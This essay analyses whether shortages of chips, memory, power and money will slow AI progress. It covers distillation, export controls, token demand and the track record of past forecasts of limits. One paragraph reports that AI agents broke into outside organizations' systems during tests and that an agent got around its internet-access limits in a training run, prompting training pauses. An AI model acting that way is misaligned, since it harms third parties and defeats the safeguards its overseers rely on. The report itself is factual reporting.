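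Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called *distillation*. This works much better for some skills than for others. Epoch AI looked at small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on a set of math problems, where R1 scored 97%, but only 34% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 72%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, though around 4 billion are enough to distill R1.

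Anthropic calls the export controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones only because of their developers' talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and wants tighter rules. China's government denies accusations of distillation, and its embassy said claims that Moonshot had trained on restricted chips in other countries were unfounded, Heffernan reports.

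The Institute for Progress has tried to work out how much distillation matters. According to Heffernan, it credits American developers with 16 times as much training compute, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. One can check the 13 months with a simple formula:

lag = ln(compute ratio) / ln(annual growth in effective compute)

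*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and a developer with a sixteenth of the compute is about 12 months behind. If distillation halves that lag, it has the same effect as reducing the ratio from 16 to its square root, 4, so it would be worth about four times as much compute. However, the institute counts everything it can't otherwise explain as distillation, so some of that fourfold gain may come from rented chips, better methods or training aimed at particular tests. Using different evidence, Epoch AI also concluded that distillation probably saves several-fold but less than tenfold.

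The formula also explains how the lag can stay the same while both sides improve. A constant disadvantage in compute keeps Chinese developers a fixed number of months behind, and the lag grows only if the disadvantage grows.

### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of roughly threefold a year. Later work at Epoch that compared models across many tests put the gain at about sixfold. Aaron Scher, a researcher in AI governance, estimated a gain of 16- to 60-fold in 2025 by looking at how much less compute later models needed to match an earlier one.

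The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Test scores reflect improvements in reasoning methods and training data that a measure of text prediction mostly misses. Developers can also tune a model to the tests. A developer catching up with an existing model may use distillation, so rapid catching up doesn't imply equally fast progress at the frontier.

The estimates have very different implications for what would happen if training compute stopped growing. The table starts from the current trend of fivefold growth a year and assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate:

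| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute | Pace that would remain with constant training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 41% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 53% |
| 16-fold | 80-fold | 63% |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 72% |

The last column compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts the same. Progress would slow in every case but not stop. The percentages are too high if better algorithms also depend on growing amounts of compute.

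Epoch AI gives several reasons to think that advances in AI methods depend on compute. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, partly because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, bring greater efficiency gains in larger training runs. Google and OpenAI, which have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, the research on how performance grows with scale, and the first reasoning models. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can copy much of this work, have used more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

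Developers with little compute have more reason to save it, and they lose less when an unusual method fails. DeepSeek invented a way to compress the memory that a model uses to keep track of a conversation, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. It published both, so other companies could adopt them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reduce the compute that Chinese industry needs to use AI, which limits what restrictions on chips can achieve.

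The most likely explanation for the steady lag between Chinese and American developers is that methods spread quickly in both directions. A small academic team nearly reproduced DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. The lag doesn't settle the argument, because Chinese developers should have caught up if scarcity had made them improve their methods much faster than American ones, and DeepSeek should have done much worse than it did if each developer's efficiency depended only on its own compute.

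The Chinese case is a limited guide to a worldwide shortage because Chinese developers could copy from American companies that had plenty of compute to test new ideas. If everyone's compute stopped growing, nobody would be far enough ahead to copy from.

### Rationing of AI services in 2026

In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic had made sessions use up their limits faster at busy times, stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions, and lowered a default setting for how its coding assistant thinks. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while weekly users of its coding assistant, Codex, rose to four million. The article presents the closure as a sign of pressure on compute, but OpenAI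 may also have had commercial reasons.

Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, told Scientific American that flat-rate plans suit most internet services because a heavy user costs little more to serve than a light one. With AI, ten times as much use costs the provider about ten times as much. Companies could raise prices, but he thought they preferred usage limits so that everyone could still use their products.

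Epoch AI found that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data center and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. The shortage therefore moved chips from xAI, which had fewer customers, to Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter.

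At AI companies, customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Heim said research and development seemed to take about 60% of these companies' compute. If a company quadruples its total compute in a year but cuts the research share from 60% to 40% to serve more customers, its research compute still grows 2.7-fold. A shortage of inference capacity can thus slow the growth of research compute without shrinking it, as long as total compute keeps rising quickly.

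### The gap between token demand and supply

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. It calculated capacity as if all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole request at once, and the speed of calculation limits this stage. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the parameters from memory again for every token. At 4 bits each, Kimi's parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so each reading takes at least 0.87 milliseconds. One reading can serve many users, so it is worthwhile to handle about 870 at once when requests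 have 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Above that number, calculation becomes the bottleneck. After comparing its estimates with 111 real tests, Epoch lowered its figure for a GB200 rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000.

Longer inputs sharply reduce capacity. All the chips together could produce 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000, a length that coding agents can easily reach.

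For demand, Epoch supposed that every programmer who uses AI daily, about 47% of 30 million, used it as intensively as Meta's employees or up to the limit reported for some of Apple's engineers. They would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The formula for the time to a ceiling shows how much the date of a shortage depends on these guesses:

| Length of input | Time to a shortage at the lower demand | Time to a shortage at the higher demand |
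|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 10 months | Already short |

Epoch acknowledges its estimates are highly uncertain. The chips it counted provide only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so total capacity is larger, but companies also use many of those chips for research. Nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are or how many of the tokens come from small ones. Prices also changed while demand was growing.

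The tenfold growth rate comes from Google's token counts and from an estimate for all providers by the research firm Exponential View. Its more basic weakness is that both sources count tokens that companies actually served, so supply must have grown just as fast. Providers could have achieved this with smaller models, better software or idle chips. Epoch's rate of 3.4 leaves out such changes because it assumes a fixed model size. Epoch's estimate therefore shows that providers could not have met this growth with large models alone.

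Hardware has also improved faster for agents than the May estimate assumed. In November, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents was growing 4.6-fold a year, based on a new index that also measures memory and communication between chips. If demand grew tenfold a year, it would outgrow this capacity by a factor of 2.2 each year, compared with 2.9 at the earlier rate.

Efficiency can close the rest of the gap for tasks that don't need the newest models. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even the lowest rate nearly offsets tenfold growth in use. But many users move to better models as soon as they appear, and lower costs lead to new uses, which is known as the rebound effect. Epoch expected the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to switch to smaller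 ones, which would soon be as good as the best models of May 2026.

### The pace of capability in 2025 and 2026

The rationing of 2026 did not visibly slow improvement in the best models. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 15 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

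These scores can't show how fast models would have improved with more chips. Companies decided at least a year in advance how much compute to buy for the models of 2026, so a shortage that began in 2026 may affect later models more. A higher score also doesn't mean a model can do a job. In November, Epoch tested six models, including the two with the highest scores, on its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

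Epoch AI expects another kind of slowdown in a few years. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their combined share would double in about two and a half years, and they would use most of the total within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop then, because chips would still improve and researchers could find better methods with a fixed amount of compute.

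The documented interruptions to frontier training in 2026 followed safety incidents. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after finding that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests. In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other tool-use training of its most capable models.

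## What the cases share and where they differ

The table gives the main prediction from each of the eight cases. Of the five predictions whose dates have passed, three failed and two came true.

| Prediction | Date made | Type of limit | Outcome | Delay to progress | What moved the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light can't print features below 1.4 micrometers | 1977 | Supposed hard limit | Wrong | None | Larger lenses, better resists, shorter wavelengths |
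| Heat will end the rise in clock speeds | 1999–2001 | Hard limit | Right | Over 20 years so far | Nothing, but designers added cores instead |
| Computing will use half of US electricity in a decade | 1999 | Supply lag | Wrong | None | Efficiency, and a starting figure that was far too high |
| The growth of training runs will become unaffordable | 2018–2022 | Price rise | Right: growth slowed to four- to fivefold a year | Lasting slowdown | Bigger budgets and cheaper compute allowed slower growth |
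| High-quality text will run out before 2026 | 2022 | Finite stock | Wrong; the revised date of 2026–2032 is **unresolved** | None known | Filtered web pages, repetition, model-written text |
| Memory will stay scarce until 2030 | 2026 | Supply lag | **Unresolved** | Unknown | New factories, mostly from 2028 |
| Electricity will limit training runs before chips do | 2024 | Supply lag | **Unresolved** | None known for frontier training; individual sites opened late | On-site gas power |
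| Export controls will hold back Chinese AI | 2022 | Supply restricted by law | **Unresolved** | About 7 months behind | Rented chips, distillation, cheaper methods |

The last row differs from the others, because officials who restrict chip sales are trying to create a shortage rather than forecast one.

### Recurring errors

Many forecasters treated the technology of their day as fixed. The lithographers of 1977 assumed that lenses would not improve, and Epoch AI's researchers assumed in 2022 that developers would keep preferring the same kinds of text. Geologists have often made the same mistake. Crawford quotes Pennsylvania's state geologist, who in 1885 called oil "a temporary and vanishing phenomenon", and Ira Joralemon, who in 1924 expected the world's copper to last "hardly a score of years".

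Other forecasters extrapolated demand without considering what buyers would pay. Shortages raise prices, and some customers then stop buying. When memory became expensive in 2026, Gartner expected PC shipments to fall by 10%, which would leave more memory for AI companies. Lohn and Musser avoided this error because they extrapolated training costs only in order to show that the trend could not continue.

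Some forecasters also started from wrong figures. In 1999, Huber and Mills overestimated the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. They expected all computing to use half of US electricity in 2010, but data centers used about 2% that year, according to NASEO, an association of American state energy officials.

Miscounting a resource matters less when demand for it grows fast. An eightfold error shifts the predicted date of a shortage by 15 years if demand grows as fast as it did at American data centers between 2000 and 2005, but by only a year and a half if demand grows fourfold a year.

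### What the accurate forecasts had in common

Borkar, Carey, and Lohn and Musser each identified a factor that had kept a trend going and explained why that factor would soon run out. Falling voltage had sustained the rise in clock speeds, and researchers' ability to multiply small budgets had sustained the growth of training runs. Eric Masanet did the same for data centers. Northwestern Engineering's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020) quotes him as saying there was enough potential for efficiency gains "to last several more years".

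These forecasters also predicted only that a particular trend would end, and left open what engineers would do next. A forecast like Borkar's can be correct about one input and still be a poor guide to overall progress.

Common features are easy to find in a handful of successes after the fact. The lithographers of 1977 also had a clear explanation for the limit they predicted, but they based their numbers mostly on the equipment then in use, while Borkar based his on physics.

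A limit also has to be close to current practice to be useful for forecasting. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, compares "loose" and "tight" limits. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is a loose limit because today's chips use so much more energy that it doesn't constrain their designers. Markov adds that engineers' difficulties with new technologies may point to limits nobody has identified yet, so an obstacle that looks like an ordinary engineering problem could turn out to be permanent.

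### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Several researchers have checked large sets of old forecasts, which gives a less selective picture than famous examples. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy Project, Mullins and her team extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 documents, most of them published between the 1960s and 1990, and the team determined the outcomes of 435.

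Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the error in its timing was no more than 30% of the interval between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 35% of the forecasts succeeded.

| Forecasts | Successful | Checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Based on models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
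| Based on expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |
| About technology | 47 | 128 | 37% |
| About natural resources | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| About energy | 10 | 32 | 31% |

The gap between trends and expert opinion is less conclusive than it looks, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single study published by RAND in 1964, and its questions may have been harder. The test is also lenient for distant dates, since a 30-year forecast could be nine years off in either direction and still pass. Two of the three forecasts from *The Limits to Growth* succeeded, which is better than its reputation suggests, but three forecasts are too few to show much and can't include the collapse itself.

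*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that accuracy depended on the method and the length of the forecast. It concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Since most disputes about AI's limits are about timing, this favors explicit calculations over surveys of opinion. Mullins found no significant difference in accuracy between 10-year forecasts and longer ones, so the advantage of a short horizon may disappear after the first decade.

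Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than other technology forecasts. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Judges rated fewer than half of them as good and timely, but about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct. Fye and colleagues also found that computer and robotics forecasts were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why. Steady improvement in chips may have helped by making forecasts that assumed more computing power more likely to come true. If so, this record is less useful for judging forecasts that the improvement will end.

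*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions of change with predictions that things would stay the same. Neither kind was significantly more accurate, and specific expertise didn't improve accuracy. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. By analogy, the effect of a power shortage on AI should be harder to forecast than the shortage itself.

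None of these studies separates forecasts of limits from other forecasts, so we can't use them to work out how often predicted limits fail. They do show errors in both directions. Mullins found, as did Fye and colleagues, that forecasters were about as likely to predict an event too early as too late. Intel's promise of 10-gigahertz processors by 2005 was as wrong as the limit on lithography predicted in 1977, but it rarely appears in lists of failed predictions about limits.

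### Why past failures are weak evidence

People remember failed forecasts because they make good stories. Suppose experts made 20 forecasts of limits and ten came true. If writers later retell eight of the failures and two of the successes, readers will think 80% of such forecasts fail, when the true figure is 50%. Choosing cases after the outcome is known has the same effect, and all the older cases in the table were chosen that way.

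The Simon–Ehrlich bet shows how one memorable result can mislead. Simon's win became a standard argument against scarcity, although Kiel and colleagues found that Ehrlich would have won most ten-year bets over the past century. *Better lucky than good* treats the bet as a short sale, in which Simon sold Ehrlich's metals hoping to buy them back for less, to examine how the choice of metals, their amounts and the dates affected the result.

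A reader who knew only Crawford would conclude that warnings are usually wrong. The *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* reports have the opposite bias, because most of their cases are hazards that people were warned about but did nothing to prevent, as Hansen and Tickner note in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 cases that people had described as regulatory false alarms to determine which really were.

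Five settled predictions are also a small sample. Even if they were independent and fairly chosen, three failures out of five would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. They aren't independent, because optical lithography kept making transistors smaller, which made servers more efficient and helped make the forecast about the internet's electricity use wrong.

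The unresolved AI cases overlap even more. The same few companies buy the chips, memory and power, so a fall in AI spending could end all three shortages at once. That would look like three failed forecasts, but it would provide little evidence of how well supply responds to shortages, because weak demand would have ended them.

### When a warning changes the outcome

A forecast can also be *self-defeating*, meaning that people believe it and respond with investment that proves it wrong. After Kogge's group warned in 2008 that no technology in sight could deliver an exascale computer on 20 megawatts, the US Department of Energy paid companies to develop the technology needed, and Frontier roughly met the target. Crawford gives an older example, in which the expected exhaustion of natural fertilizer led chemists to develop synthetic fertilizer.

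Where nobody expects a shortage, companies may fail to prevent one, as happened when memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024.

People can also waste money by acting on a bad warning. Crawford tells how Andrew Carnegie and a partner dug a pool to hold 100,000 barrels of oil, which they expected to sell for $10 a barrel once the wells ran dry. They lost many thousands of barrels while they waited and eventually gave up. Carl Bosch, the German industrialist, spent enormous sums making gasoline from coal because he expected oil to become scarce.

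So it matters why a forecast failed. If people acted on a warning and prevented the shortage, that is a reason to take similar warnings seriously. If the forecaster miscounted, as Mills did, that is a reason to check the next forecaster's numbers. We can't use a list of failed predictions to decide whether to ignore the next one unless we know why each failed.

Investment can prevent a predicted shortage only if there is enough time to build. When Epoch AI warned in 2024 that power could limit training runs in 2030, developers had about six years to respond. That is long enough to order gas turbines but too short to build most new transmission lines.

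### Why efficiency can't repeat the result of the 2010s

The plateau in data centers' electricity use is the most encouraging precedent for AI, but demand was growing far more slowly then than it is now. The number of applications grew 26% a year between 2010 and 2018, and energy efficiency improved almost as quickly. Koomey describes that rate of improvement as much greater than in other key sectors of the economy.

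AI hardware is improving slightly faster than that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers rose 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

| | Data centers, 2010–2018 | New AI capacity since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing per year | 1.26-fold | 2.5-fold |
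| Gain in energy efficiency per year | 1.25-fold | 1.34-fold |
| Growth in power needed per year | 1.01-fold | 1.87-fold |
| Growth in power needed over eight years | 1.06-fold | About 150-fold |

The columns measure computing differently, since an application is not a fixed amount of calculation, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. In the 2010s, efficiency gains offset about 97% of the growth in computing, measured on a logarithmic scale. They now offset about a third. New power has to cover the rest unless efficiency doubles every nine months, rather than roughly every 2.4 years, as it does now.

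The 2.5-fold rate applies to new chips, and the total stock of AI compute has recently grown even faster, according to Epoch AI.

One-time power savings wouldn't help for long. Epoch AI estimates that graphics processors use about 40% of the power in AI data centers, and cooling and other equipment use the rest. If engineers could eliminate all the other uses, the same power would support 2.5 times as many processors. At current rates, growth would use up that saving in about a year and a half.

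Better algorithms could in principle make up the difference. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, and hardware becomes 1.34 times as efficient, the energy needed falls to about a quarter. A company that only kept offering last year's model to the same users would need less electricity every year. In practice, developers use the gains to train better models and serve more people, so their total power demand keeps rising.

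### The case that supply will respond

People who expect supply to respond to demand can accept this arithmetic, because new supply has already met most of the growth in demand. Efficiency gains fell far short of demand, yet AI data centers reached about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years. In April 2026, it projected that OpenAI's Stargate project would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, although only 0.3 gigawatts was operating at the time.

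AI companies can also afford to pay extra to get electricity sooner, because it costs much less than the chips it powers. High prices give suppliers a reason to expand, as TSMC did with chip packaging.

Developers can also substitute one way of improving models for another. The best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. A forecast based only on the older training methods would have missed much of that improvement.

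Crawford goes further and argues that the true limits to growth are too distant to affect decisions today. The sunlight reaching the earth carries almost 10,000 times as much energy as people use. But energy use that grew 1.87-fold a year would increase 10,000-fold in about 15 years. His argument works for an economy that grows a few percent a year, but it can't justify expecting AI's current growth rate to last for decades.

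### The case for a slowdown around 2030

The strongest argument for a slowdown is about money rather than physical limits. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI. For new computing capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips has to grow by a factor of 2.5 / 1.49, or about 68% a year. That is close to the 70% annual growth in the largest technology companies' capital spending.

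Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. The table extends that figure at two growth rates, assuming that US output is $32 trillion in 2026 and grows 4% a year. The slower rate of spending growth is roughly what JPMorgan's forecast for 2027 implies.

| Year | Share of US output if spending grows 70% a year | Share if it grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2% | 2% |
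| 2028 | 6% | 5% |
| 2030 | 16% | 10% |
| 2032 | 44% | 21% |

These companies build data centers around the world, so the table only illustrates scale. Still, four companies are unlikely to find investors for spending equal to 16% of US output unless AI is already earning enormous sums. Even at the slower rate, spending would pass that level within about two more years.

Investors would also pay for smaller improvements. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an estimate that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased its success rate at writing programs from about 65% to 75%. The same estimate has a trillion-dollar model reaching just over 91%. At that rate, each tenfold increase in spending removes only about a quarter of the remaining failures. These numbers are dated because developers have since found other ways to improve coding, but returns would still have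 to grow very quickly to justify tenfold increases in cost.

Supporters of the first view can reply that if AI earned trillions of dollars, it could pay for trillions in investment, and the economy might grow faster as a result. The main disagreement is therefore whether revenue can keep up with spending. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an estimate that large technology companies needed about $600 billion in annual revenue to break even on their AI data centers and were about $500 billion short. Revenue has grown rapidly since then, but so has spending, and the largest builders' free cash flow has turned negative.

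Both sides could be partly right. Suppliers could deliver everything companies order while investors refuse to let orders keep growing by 70% a year. If spending on chips leveled off and performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate, each year companies would still add about 1.5 times as much computing capacity as they did the year before.
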